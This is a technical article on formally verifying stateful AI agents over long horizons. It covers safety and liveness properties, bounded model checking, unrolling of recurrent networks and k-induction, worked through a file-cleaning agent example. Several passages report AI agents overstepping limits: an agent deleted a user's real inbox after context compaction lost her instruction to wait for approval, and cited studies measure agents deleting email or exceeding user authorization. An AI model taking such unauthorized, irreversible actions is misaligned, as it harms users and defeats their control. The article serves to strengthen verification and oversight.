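# Verifying properties of stateful agents over long horizons

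## An agent with memory as a system of states

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case its description allows, including cases that nobody has tested. Computer scientists developed the main techniques for circuits and conventional programs. More recently they have turned to AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose an action. A typical goal is to prove that an agent never deletes a file without approval.

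Memory makes such proofs harder. An agent with memory carries information from one step to the next, so its next action depends on both its current input and what it has stored. It can behave well for a thousand steps and badly on the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents of this kind built on large language models. They explain that if an agent resets after every task, its designer can argue for its safety one task at a time by showing that the current instructions are clean and the current actions are authorized, because the past is irrelevant. That argument fails once stored records can influence, or even authorize, the next action.

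Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval before acting. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this arrangement worked for weeks on a test inbox before the agent deleted her real one in February 2026. Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a short summary, and that her instruction to wait was lost. If she is right, the weeks of good behaviour were evidence only of how the agent behaved with short histories.

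### The closed loop

The standard model of such an agent has few parts. In the notation of Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, x is the state of the environment, meaning everything outside the agent that matters to the question. The agent does not see x directly. It receives an observation o(x), which may leave things out, and it holds a memory h. A function r takes the observation and the memory and produces an action a together with a new memory h′:

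(a, h′) = r(o(x), h)

The environment then moves to a new state x′, which is some member of the set τ(x, a) of states that could follow:

x′ ∈ τ(x, a)

The cycle then repeats from x′ and h′. Engineers call this a closed loop because the action affects the environment, which supplies the next observation. The model uses a set of possible next states because nobody knows in advance what a user will ask for or what a server will return. An environment modeled this way, with no probabilities assigned to the possible states, is called non-deterministic.

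In verification, a "state" includes everything that determines what can happen next. For an agent with memory, the state is the pair (x, h), where x is the environment state and h is the memory. From this pair, r computes the action and the new memory, and τ then gives every environment state that could follow. The environment state alone is not enough, because the same x with different memories can lead to different actions. Similarly, Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) describes a program's state by the values of its variables and the point each process has reached, because the variables alone do not determine which instruction runs next.

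A transition system consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation that defines which states can follow which. A run is a sequence of states that starts with an initial state and satisfies the relation at every step. For an agent with memory, the states are the pairs (x, h). Hosseini and colleagues define runs over these pairs but write their properties about x alone, because what matters is whether the file is gone, not what the agent remembered. Proving these properties still requires accounting for h.

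Memory takes three main forms. A recurrent neural network carries a fixed number of hidden values and overwrites them at every step. A sliding window holds a limited number of the most recent entries. A language model's context (the text it reads before producing each output) behaves like a sliding window if nothing intervenes. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) reports that when the context fills, the session either ends or silently loses its oldest content. A growing store, such as a folder of notes or a searchable archive of past conversations, has no fixed limit, which affects what questions a proof can settle. Ding and colleagues would also include task lists, permissions and saved credentials. Anything that can change the next action has to appear in x or h, because a proof that omits it is about a different system.

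### A file-cleaning agent

Consider an agent that tidies a folder. Its memory is a context of at most 200 entries, which starts with one entry, the rule "delete nothing without approval". At each step, the agent receives one request, either to read a file or to delete a file without the user's approval. It handles the request, then appends one entry to its context as a record. It carries out every read, and it refuses a deletion if and only if the rule is still in its context.

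The agent has two versions, which differ only in what happens when the context overflows. In version A, the software drops the oldest entry, even if that entry is the rule. In version B, the software pins the rule and drops the oldest of the other entries.

| Step | Entries at the start of the step | Deletion request in version A | Deletion request in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the rule) | refused | refused |
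| 100 | 100 | refused | refused |
| 200 | 200 (context full) | refused | refused |
| 201 | 200 (one entry has dropped out) | carried out | refused |

At the start of step 200, the context is full and the rule is still its first entry. The agent refuses any deletion requested at this step and appends its record. That makes 201 entries, one too many, so version A removes the rule. A violation can therefore first occur at step 201. If the request at that step is a read, no violation occurs, and the run continues without the rule.

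In the loop's notation, x consists of the folder's contents and the waiting request, o(x) is the request, and h is the context. Under τ, either kind of request can follow any action. Since no deletion in this example has approval, a violation appears in x as a missing file.

Suppose every file is in place and a request to delete the same report is waiting, once at step 200 and once at step 201. The two environment states are identical, but version A refuses in one case and deletes in the other. A verifier that ignored h would need one of two poor substitutes. It could allow any memory alongside each x, including a context without the rule, but it would then warn of a deletion at step 1 in both versions. Or it could freeze the memory at its initial value, with the rule in place, but it would then report that both versions are safe forever. Freezing the memory wrongly treats the agent as if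 it reset after every task.

The two versions take the same action on every request for the first 200 steps. Even if an engineer tested all 2^200 possible request sequences of that length (roughly 1.6 × 10^60), the results would give no evidence about which version was running.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport named the two basic kinds of property: a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made these definitions exact by treating a property P as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P.

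"The agent never carries out an unapproved deletion" is a safety property. If version A deletes a file without approval at step 201, the run violates the property regardless of what the agent does later. "The agent eventually reads a file" is a liveness property. Ten thousand deletion requests in a row do not violate it, because the next request may be a read. Only an infinite run with no reads violates it, so observing a run for a finite number of steps cannot show a violation.

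A finite run of a long-running agent can refute "no unapproved deletion, ever" but cannot confirm it, because a violation may still lie ahead. A clean log of 200 steps, or of 200,000, therefore leaves a claim about all future steps open. The reverse is true of "eventually reads a file", which a single read confirms but no finite run can refute. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the term "guarantee property" for a property that a finite run can always confirm. Guarantee properties are exactly the complements of safety properties.

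Adding a deadline turns many liveness properties into safety properties. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) argues that this is useful in practice, because a guarantee that a result will arrive "eventually" is of little use to someone who wants it within two seconds. With the deadline added, two seconds without a result violate the property. The same work points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. For example, a file-cleaning agent that refused every request would never delete a file, but it would be useless. A usable specification therefore tends to need both kinds of property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

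Safety and liveness also call for different proofs. A safety proof shows that some fact, called an invariant, holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For version B, the invariant is easy to guess, namely that the rule is in the context.

### What a guarantee covers

Bounded assurance guarantees that a property holds for a stated number of steps, called the horizon, from stated initial states. Unbounded assurance guarantees that the property holds at every step, however long the run. Version A has only bounded assurance, with a horizon of 200 steps, while Version B has unbounded assurance. One way to obtain bounded assurance is unrolling, which copies the system once per step so that a whole run becomes a single formula.

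The earlier proof applies only to runs that begin from the stated initial states. If version A starts from a saved context that already holds 150 entries, with the rule first among them, the rule drops out after 51 steps instead of 200, which does not contradict the proof.

Many methods do not check a full run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates tools that examine one decision at a time from tools that follow the agent and its environment over many steps. The single-decision tools are more mature, but small errors can compound, so an agent that withstands disturbances at each step may still reach an unsafe state over a long run. In the file-cleaning example, a check of one decision with the rule in view would pass without revealing what happens at step 201.

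A verification method takes a model and a property and returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". The method is sound if its "proved" is always right, and complete if it always returns "proved" or "refuted" given enough time. Users can accept an occasional "unknown", but they need soundness because a wrong "proved" would give them false confidence. Marzari and colleagues note that, for neural networks, the computation needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many tools therefore give up completeness.

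They usually do so through over-approximation, which replaces the system with a simpler model that allows every real behaviour and possibly some that the system can't produce. If the simpler model has no bad run, neither does the real system. If it does have one, that run may be an artefact of the simplification, so the result is "unknown". Allowing any memory alongside each x, as above, over-approximates the file-cleaning agent, but it is too coarse to be useful.

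Hosseini and colleagues give a small example in which the slack in the computed bounds grows with time. Their recurrent network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes two intermediate values, y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. Its output z, which starts at 0 and also serves as its memory, becomes max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z) at each step. The property to prove is that z never exceeds 2. A fast, sound method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. It finds that y₁ can reach 1 and that y₂ can be as low as 0, so its upper bound on z rises by 1 per step. The method proves the property at step 2, but at step 3 the bound reaches 3 and the method returns "unknown". Because y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, y₁ can never exceed y₂, and z actually stays at 0. An exact method that tracks this connection proves the property at step 3.

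### Impossible failures and improbable ones

The models above describe only which next states are possible. A probabilistic model also gives each one a probability, and the claim to verify changes from "no possible run fails" to "runs fail with low probability".

If each request to version A independently has one chance in a thousand of being a deletion, a run of 210 steps has about a 1% chance of a violation, because the agent is exposed only during the last ten steps. It is then true that at most 1% of such runs fail, but false that no run of 210 steps fails. The probabilistic claim depends on how common deletions are. On a day when one request in ten is a deletion, the same 210 steps end in a violation about 65% of the time. The guarantee for 200 steps holds even if every request is a deletion. Both kinds of claim are useful, and the section on failure over many steps discusses the per-step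 risk, which is the probability of a violation at a given step if none has occurred before.

Probability is hard to avoid with language models, because they follow rules less reliably than the file-cleaning agent does. The agent's "if and only if" is an idealisation, and experiments show it failing in both directions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreates Yue's situation using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the instruction not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them. In the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction, the agent deleted email in 28 and nothing in 47. In the 25 where the summary kept it, the agent still deleted email in two. When the researchers restated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted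 email in 13 of 100 sessions.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) obtained a result much closer to versions A and B. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule that was in full view, broke it in 30% of episodes after compaction, and never broke it when the software pinned the rule through compaction. Each zero rate comes from 189 episodes, which is good evidence that the true rate is low but far from proof that no run fails.

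An agent may stop following a rule even when the rule is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how often models obeyed prohibitions as a conversation grew, with the rules still in the context. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. However, Gemma 4 31B's compliance barely fell, and a ban on bullet points is a weak proxy for a ban on deleting files. Agents also exceed stated limits in more realistic work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents doing everyday tasks went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates between 10.5% and 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it.

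A proof that version B never deletes a file therefore depends on two premises. The first is that the rule stays in the context, which is a fact about ordinary software and can be proved. The second is that the agent obeys the rule whenever the rule is in the context. This is true by definition for the file-cleaning agent, but for a language model the evidence so far is measured rates of compliance.

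## Unrolling a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking searches every run of a system, up to a chosen length, for one that breaks a property. Model checkers automatically explore the possible states of a circuit or program. In the 1990s the leading tools stored sets of states in compact graphs called binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which for large designs needed more memory than the available computers had. To avoid this problem, *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) replaced the diagrams with a single logical formula that describes all runs of a given length. A SAT solver then determines whether any assignment of true and false values to the variables makes the formula true. On a 16-bit multiplier circuit, a BDD-based checker needed more than a gigabyte of memory at the ninth output bit, while one SAT solver finished all sixteen bits in about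 18 minutes.

### A run as one formula

Let s₀ be the state at the start of a run, s₁ the state after one step, and so on up to sₖ. Write I(s) for "s is an initial state", T(s, s′) for "s′ can follow s" and bad(s) for "s violates the property". For a safety property, the formula that Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, give amounts to this, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

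I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

The formula describes a run that starts in an initial state, takes k transitions, and includes a bad state at some point. Unrolling means copying the transition relation k times, once per step. The solver can choose any contents for the states, including what the environment does, as long as they make the formula true.

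If the formula is satisfiable, the values the solver finds give a counterexample, a complete run that an engineer can replay state by state. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run from any initial state reaches a bad state within k transitions, which is bounded assurance with horizon k. Engineers usually start with a small k and raise it, so the first counterexample they find is the shortest.

Software tools still work this way. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a checker for C, Python, Rust and several other languages. The checker unrolls a program k times and passes the formula to an SMT solver, which is similar to a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic and arrays directly. According to the paper, the strength of bounded model checking is that it finds shallow bugs quickly, and its main limitation is that it can't prove a program correct when the program's runs have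 no fixed length.

### Version A at depths 200 and 201

The file-cleaning agent is small enough to encode by hand. Four facts determine what it can do next: the number of entries in its context (c), whether the rule is among them (r), whether the waiting request is a read or a deletion (q), and whether a file is missing (d). The wording of the other entries doesn't affect its actions, so the model can leave it out.

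Initially c is 1, r is true, d is false and q can be either request. At each step:

- c rises by 1 until it reaches 200, and then stays there.
- r stays true in version B. In version A it becomes false after the first step that begins with c at 200.
- d becomes true if q is a deletion and r is false, and then stays true.
- q takes either value, because the user may ask for anything.

Eight true/false variables are enough to store a number up to 200, which brings the total for each state to 11. A run of 201 steps has 202 states and so takes 2,222 variables, which a modern solver can easily handle.

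For version A at depth 200, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and this one result covers all 2^200 request sequences. Because r is true from s₀ to s₁₉₉, the agent refuses every deletion request in the first 200 steps, and d stays false through s₂₀₀.

At depth 201 the answer changes to "satisfiable". The rule is gone in s₂₀₀, so the solver sets the request in that state to a deletion, and d becomes true in s₂₀₁. The first 200 requests in the counterexample can be anything. An engineer reading it sees r switch from true to false between s₁₉₉ and s₂₀₀ and can trace this change directly to the line of code that drops the oldest entry.

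A check to depth 200 cannot detect a failure one step later. The choice of depth therefore matters a great deal, and in practice computing time often determines it. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, report that the method outperformed decision diagrams at depths of typically no more than 60 to 80 cycles. A check of version A to that depth would have found nothing wrong.

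### How deep is deep enough

For a system with finitely many states, there is always some depth beyond which no new violation can appear. Clarke and colleagues call this depth a completeness threshold. If a bounded check finds no counterexample up to the threshold, the property holds for runs of every length.

A check covers every state the agent can reach if it goes as deep as the initialised diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to reach any of those states from an initial state by the shortest route. Version B's context fills up after 199 transitions, and from then on the agent only revisits states that it could already have reached. Its initialised diameter is therefore 199, and an "unsatisfiable" answer at that depth proves that version B never deletes a file without approval, however long it runs. Version A has an initialised diameter of 201, because the states with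 a missing file take 201 steps to reach, and a check to that depth finds the violation.

Engineers rarely know such a number. Clarke and colleagues point out that the smallest threshold is 0 if the property holds and otherwise equals the length of the shortest counterexample, so finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds. Engineers can instead work out a larger but safe depth from the system's structure, ignoring the property. One such depth is the diameter, but Biere and colleagues could express it only with a formula that mixes "for every run" with "there exists a run", and they knew of no efficient procedure for formulas of that type.

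They proposed an easier substitute, the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. An ordinary SAT solver can check it, but it may be enormously larger than the diameter. Suppose each record in version B's context also includes whether the request was a read or a deletion, a detail that has no effect on what the agent does. The initialised diameter is still 199, but a run can now pass through every possible combination of 199 records and one waiting request before it has to repeat a state. That takes more than 10^60 steps, far too many for a proof by this method to be feasible.

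Even a known threshold may be too deep to reach. A system with n true/false variables can have 2^n states, and its threshold can be of the same order. The formula then grows exponentially with n, and the solver may need time exponential in the size of the formula. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the standard method is doubly exponential in n, while other ways of model checking the same properties are singly exponential.

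In their 1999 experiments, Biere and colleagues proved that the recurrence diameter of a circuit that rotates the contents of its registers equals the number of registers, so a shallow check was enough to prove the property. For a circuit that shares a resource among several users, they had no bound on the length of a counterexample and could show only that none existed at depths 5 and 10. In the 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues judge that bounded model checking cannot prove the absence of errors in most realistic cases. More than a decade after the method appeared, Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking*, still described the search for small thresholds as an active research topic.

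### Runs that loop back

A liveness property such as "the agent eventually reads a file" needs different treatment, because only an infinite run can violate it. Some infinite runs have a finite description. If a run returns to a state it has already visited, the environment can make the same choices again, and the system can repeat the same loop forever. Verifiers call this stem followed by a loop a lasso. If the event occurs nowhere on the lasso, it never happens on the infinite run, and the property is violated.

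Biere and colleagues illustrate the idea with a three-bit register that shifts its contents by one place at each step. It should fill with zeros, but a faulty design feeds in a 1 each time. To refute "the register is eventually all zeros", they unroll the design for two steps, which gives a path of three states. They require the last state to lead back to one of the three, and each state to have at least one bit set to 1. The solver finds a solution with every bit set to 1, in which the register stays full of ones and never becomes all zeros.

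Version B has a lasso too. If every request is a deletion, the context fills after 199 steps with the rule and 199 identical records of refusals, and the next step reproduces the same state. This lasso, with a stem of 199 steps and a loop of one step, refutes "eventually reads a file". If every record also included the time of the request, no state would recur and the search would find no lasso, although the property would still be false. In a finite system, every false liveness property has a lasso as a counterexample, but this is not guaranteed when the memory can keep taking new values.

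Hosseini and colleagues extend lasso search to neural agents, where the environment state and the agent's memory must both return to their earlier values. They restrict the search to exact methods, because an over-approximation includes states the system cannot reach, so the search could report a loop that does not exist. Even with exact sets, their printed algorithm can report a false loop. It reports a lasso whenever the states reachable at one depth overlap with those reachable at an earlier depth, but an overlap does not guarantee that any single run returns to one of its own earlier states. For example, suppose a cart starts at position 0 or 1 and moves one unit to the right at every step. Position 1 is in both the starting set {0, 1} and the next set {1, 2}, so the algorithm would report a loop, even though the cart never moves back and always reaches position 10 eventually. A reliable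 search has to find the repeat within one run, as the 1999 formula does.

### From a recurrent network to a feed-forward one

The agents so far have true/false states, but the same copying works for a recurrent network, which computes with real numbers. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses a network with a single memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step the network receives an input x between −3 and 3, replaces m with max(0, m + x) and outputs the result. For example, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

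Unrolled for five steps, it becomes

m₁ = max(0, x₁), m₂ = max(0, m₁ + x₂), …, m₅ = max(0, m₄ + x₅).

The unrolled network is feed-forward, meaning it has no memory. It takes all five inputs at once and passes them through five layers, with ordinary connections between layers carrying the value that the memory used to carry. Tools for feed-forward networks can then be used to check properties such as whether the output can reach 16. Each step adds at most 3, so the output is at most 15 after five steps and cannot reach 16. Adding a sixth copy raises the maximum to 18, which makes 16 reachable.

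Completeness thresholds are of little help here, as the same small network shows. Its memory can grow without limit, so it has infinitely many states and no finite diameter. Its output can reach 16 at step 6 at the earliest and 16,000 at step 5,334, and no single depth is enough to check every limit.

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) applied unrolling to an agent in a closed loop. They proved that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every input sequence of the chosen length, and joined the unrolled network to a model of the environment. Their test agent had 16 hidden units and balanced a pendulum by applying small forces. They asked whether, after n steps, the pendulum could have fallen more than a given angle to the left.

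For a limit of π/70 (about 2.6 degrees) and three steps, their tool returned a counterexample. In it, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes it the same way three times, and the pendulum ends just beyond the limit. The trace shows that the agent doesn't try to correct the fall, which is useful to know before retraining it.

The way the steps were unrolled greatly affected the size of the problem and the time it took. One version multiplied all inputs by the network's weights at the start and carried the results forward until they were used. The other carried the raw inputs forward, which were fewer. At eight steps, the first version produced a problem with 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds, depending on the angle. The second had 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds.

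Verifying an unrolled network still becomes slow as the horizon grows. Jacoby and colleagues note that unrolling multiplies the size of the network by the number of steps, and that the worst-case time to verify a feed-forward network grows exponentially with its size. They ran Akintunde and colleagues' tool on a small speaker-recognition network for 180 steps, and the tool had not finished after 24 hours. Their own method, which replaces the copies with an invariant (covered in a later section), took 2.5 seconds.

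### Bounds that loosen with each step

After the network is unrolled, a verifier must still determine which outputs are possible. Bound propagation, the fast method from the previous section's two-input example, tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, working layer by layer and step by step. Hosseini and colleagues call their version bound propagation through time because it passes the bounds on the agent's memory and on the environment from one step to the next.

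In that example, y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) lies between 0 and 1, y₂ = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the new output is max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z), where z is the old output. Step by step, the ranges are:

| Step | Computed range of y₁ − y₂ + z | Computed range of the new output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

The upper end of each range assumes that y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0 at the same time, which their shared inputs rule out.

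The error in the bound grows with each step because the agent has memory. Without the z term, the computed upper bound would be 1 at every step, which would prove "the output never exceeds 2" at any horizon. With the z term, each step adds an error of 1 to the errors carried over from earlier steps, so at step 200 the bound would be 200, while the true output would still be 0.

Linear bound propagation, a more precise variant, stores each bound as a linear expression in the inputs, which preserves part of the relationship between y₁ and y₂. With the usual linear bounds on max(0, ·), the bound in this example grows by 0.5 per step instead of 1, so the proof holds through step 4 and fails at step 5.

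### Exact encoding and its cost

The exact alternative is mixed-integer linear programming. It finds the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The only part of these networks that is not linear is max(0, u), and one extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, takes care of it. Let M be a number larger than u can ever be in size. Then y = max(0, u) exactly when some δ satisfies

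y ≥ 0, y ≥ u, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ u + M(1 − δ).

These inequalities force y to equal u when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. The solver then maximises the output at step 3 over all permitted inputs and compares the result with 2. It finds a maximum of 0, because y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁ when x₂ is at least x₁ and −x₁ − x₂ otherwise, and neither expression can be positive.

This method is sound and complete for a fixed horizon, but every unit in the network needs its own binary variable δ at every step. An agent with 64 recurrent units needs 640 of these variables for ten steps, not counting those for the environment. Each further step multiplies the number of combinations by 2^64. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the worst case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

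Akintunde and colleagues' procedure adds a new unrolled network at every step, covering the whole history up to that point, so a run of eight steps contains 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) uses a recursive encoding, which defines each step's memory from the memory of the step before. Eight steps then need only eight copies, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the horizon.

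The other improvement, which Hosseini and colleagues added in 2025, combines the two approaches. The verifier first runs bound propagation and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it uses the bounds to simplify the exact problem. In the example, bound propagation shows that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so max(0, x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no δ. Bounds too loose to prove the property can still remove many of these choices.

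### Ten steps of Lunar Lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that fires its engines to settle on a landing pad in unpredictable wind. The agent was a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each, followed by one linear layer. Each check asked whether the craft's tilt was within a given angle after exactly t steps. These are the times in seconds for the narrowest angle, π/30 or 6 degrees, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

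| Steps | Full unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | Recursive encoding with bound propagation (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Bound propagation settled the first three steps by itself, almost instantly. From step 4 onwards, its bounds were too loose and the exact solver was needed. The paper describes the speedup over the 2023 method at larger horizons as around an order of magnitude, but its figures show a factor of 3.5 to 4 at ten steps, depending on the angle. Compared with full unrolling, the newest method was about 170 times as fast at five steps.

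Each check covers only the tilt at step t. To show that the craft stays within the limit for the first ten steps, an engineer has to run all ten checks, which take about 18 minutes in total with the newest method.

Better encodings have reduced the computation needed for each step, but the total still compounds. Between steps 5 and 10, the newest method's time grows almost eightfold, or by about half with every step. There are too few measurements to establish that this rate would continue, but if it did, the check would take about seven hours at step 20 and about 180 years at step 50. The same paper reports nearly exponential growth in a task where two or four agents, with two recurrent layers of eight units each, move towards landmarks over horizons of up to nine steps.

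The verdicts are also limited to an approximation of the spacecraft simulator. The simulator's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which a mixed-integer linear solver cannot handle, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear functions, which are made of straight segments. Akintunde and colleagues similarly approximated the pendulum's motion with a second neural network. Engineers can make such an approximation as precise as they like by adding segments, but this also adds variables. A small error in the tilt at one step changes the next observation, and with it the agent's memory and next action. A proof for the original simulator would need a limit on how far these errors can build up over the whole horizon, and a safety margin at least that large.

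## k-induction, from k good steps to every step

A proof that a property holds for ten steps of Lunar Lander does not guarantee that the property holds at step 11. k-induction uses the same unrolled formulas as bounded model checking but adds a second query, and if both queries succeed, the property holds at every step. It extends ordinary mathematical induction by having the verifier show that k good states in a row, rather than just one, always lead to another good state.

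*Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (TU Graz, 2026) uses a small program to show how induction can shorten a proof. A variable i starts at 0, and each pass through a loop adds 1 to it, unless i equals n, in which case the program resets it to 0. The claim is that i never exceeds n. If n is a million, the program goes through 1,000,001 different states before it repeats one, so a proof based on the recurrence diameter needs about a million copies of the loop. Induction needs only one copy, because if i is at most n, the next pass adds 1 only when i is below n and otherwise resets i to 0, so i is still at most n.

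### The two queries

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described the method for circuits. The verifier chooses a number k and gives the solver two formulas. With ¬ for "not", and the rest of the notation as before, the first is the base case:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ₋₁))

This is a bounded check of the first k states of every run. The second formula is the step case:

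T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬bad(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬bad(sₖ₋₁) ∧ bad(sₖ)

It describes k good states in a row followed by a bad one. It omits the condition I(s₀), so the path can start in any state, including states that no run reaches.

If both formulas are unsatisfiable, no run ever reaches a bad state, so two finite checks cover runs of any length. To see why, suppose a run first reaches a bad state at step n. The base case rules out a bad state among the first k, so n is at least k, and the k states just before step n are all good. Those k states and the bad one after them would satisfy the step-case formula, which contradicts its being unsatisfiable.

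Raising k makes the step case easier to prove, because the path has to stay good for longer before it fails. Each increase of one also adds a copy of the system to both formulas. Sheeran and colleagues used the method on circuit designs at the chip maker Xilinx, and most of their examples needed only a small k. They proved a 64-bit counter correct in about a second with k = 1. A 1,000-bit Johnson counter, which visits only 2,000 of its 2^1000 possible states, took 44 seconds with k = 3. Adding delay stages to an 11-bit counter increased both k and the proof time: one stage needed k = 3 and 46 seconds, two needed k = 7 and 283 seconds, and three needed k = 11 and 526 seconds.

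### When the step case fails

A satisfiable base case gives a real counterexample, as in any bounded check, but a satisfiable step case gives a path that may not be part of a real run.

The file-cleaning agent shows both possibilities. With k = 50 and the property "no file is missing", both versions pass the base case, since neither can delete a file in the first 50 states, but both fail the step case. For version A, the solver could return the last part of the real run that ends with a deletion at step 201. For version B, it returns a path on which the rule is missing from the start. The user makes 49 read requests, all 50 states are good, and then the agent deletes a file.

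Version B can never get into that situation, because its software pins the rule. But the step-case formula contains only the transitions and the property, and a context without the rule is consistent with both. At k = 50, the two queries return the same pair of answers for both versions, even though the property is true only of version B.

A larger k does not help version B. Whatever k is, the solver can put k − 1 reads before the deletion, because an agent without the rule can keep reading files indefinitely without doing harm. A minimal example from TU Graz has the same structure: an unreachable good state that can either repeat or lead to a bad state. This basic version of k-induction is therefore sound but not complete, even for systems with very few states.

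### Requiring all states to differ

Sheeran and colleagues fixed this by requiring the states on the step case's path to be distinct. This never causes the verifier to miss a reachable violation, because a shortest run to a bad state never repeats a state. If it did, cutting out the steps between the two occurrences would give a shorter run to the same bad state.

With this condition, k-induction is complete for every system with finitely many states. A path that never repeats a state can't contain more states than the system has, so as k grows, either the base case finds a violation or the step case has no paths left to check.

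The k required depends on what the model records. Suppose the model of version B records only whether the rule is present and whether a file is missing, and treats the request as an outside choice at each step. Only one good state lacks the rule. At k = 1, the solver can find a step from that state to a deletion. At k = 2, a counterexample needs two different good states before the deletion. The only other good state has the rule, and version B has no transition between the two, so the step case is unsatisfiable, which completes the proof.

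Adding detail to the state gives the solver more ways to avoid a repeat:

| What the model of version B records | Smallest k that proves the property |
|---|---|
| Whether the rule is present and whether a file is missing | 2 |
| The same, plus the waiting request | 3 |
| The same, plus the number of entries (1 to 200) | 202 |
| The same, plus whether each record is of a read or a deletion | 203 |
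| The same, plus a log that grows at every step | none |

In the third row, the solver starts with one entry and no rule. Each read adds an entry until the context is full, which gives the solver 201 different good states before the deletion. TU Graz describes the general pattern, where the proof needs k = n + 1 if n unreachable good states form a chain that ends in a bad state.

The fourth row is the model whose recurrence diameter was more than 10^60. k-induction needs only 203 because it considers only paths that end in a violation. On such a path the rule is missing and every request before the last is a read, so after 200 steps the context contains only records of reads and can't change further.

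The no-repeats condition requires an inequality for every pair of states on the path, which comes to 20,503 pairs at k = 203. Sheeran and colleagues name this as the limiting factor of their method. They also point out that the longest path without repeats may be far longer than the shortest path between the same two states. Allowing only shortest paths would reduce k, but the formula would then have to encode that no shorter path exists, which a plain SAT solver can't handle.

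### A log that never repeats

The last row of the table is the important one for agents with memory. Suppose version B also appends every request to a log on disk, with no limit on its length. The log grows at every step, so no state can equal an earlier one, and the distinct-states condition excludes no paths. For every k, the solver can again start without the rule, make k − 1 reads and then delete a file. A step counter or a clock reading in the state has the same effect. A real disk is finite, so some k would work, but it would be roughly as large as the number of entries the disk can hold.

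The property is still true, and the reason is as simple as before. In this example, an engineer can fix the proof by leaving the log out of the model, since the agent never reads it. This doesn't work if the agent reads its notes before acting, as most language-model agents do. The other fix is to prove separately that the rule is always in the context and add that fact to the step case, after which k = 1 is enough. The next section covers how to find such facts.

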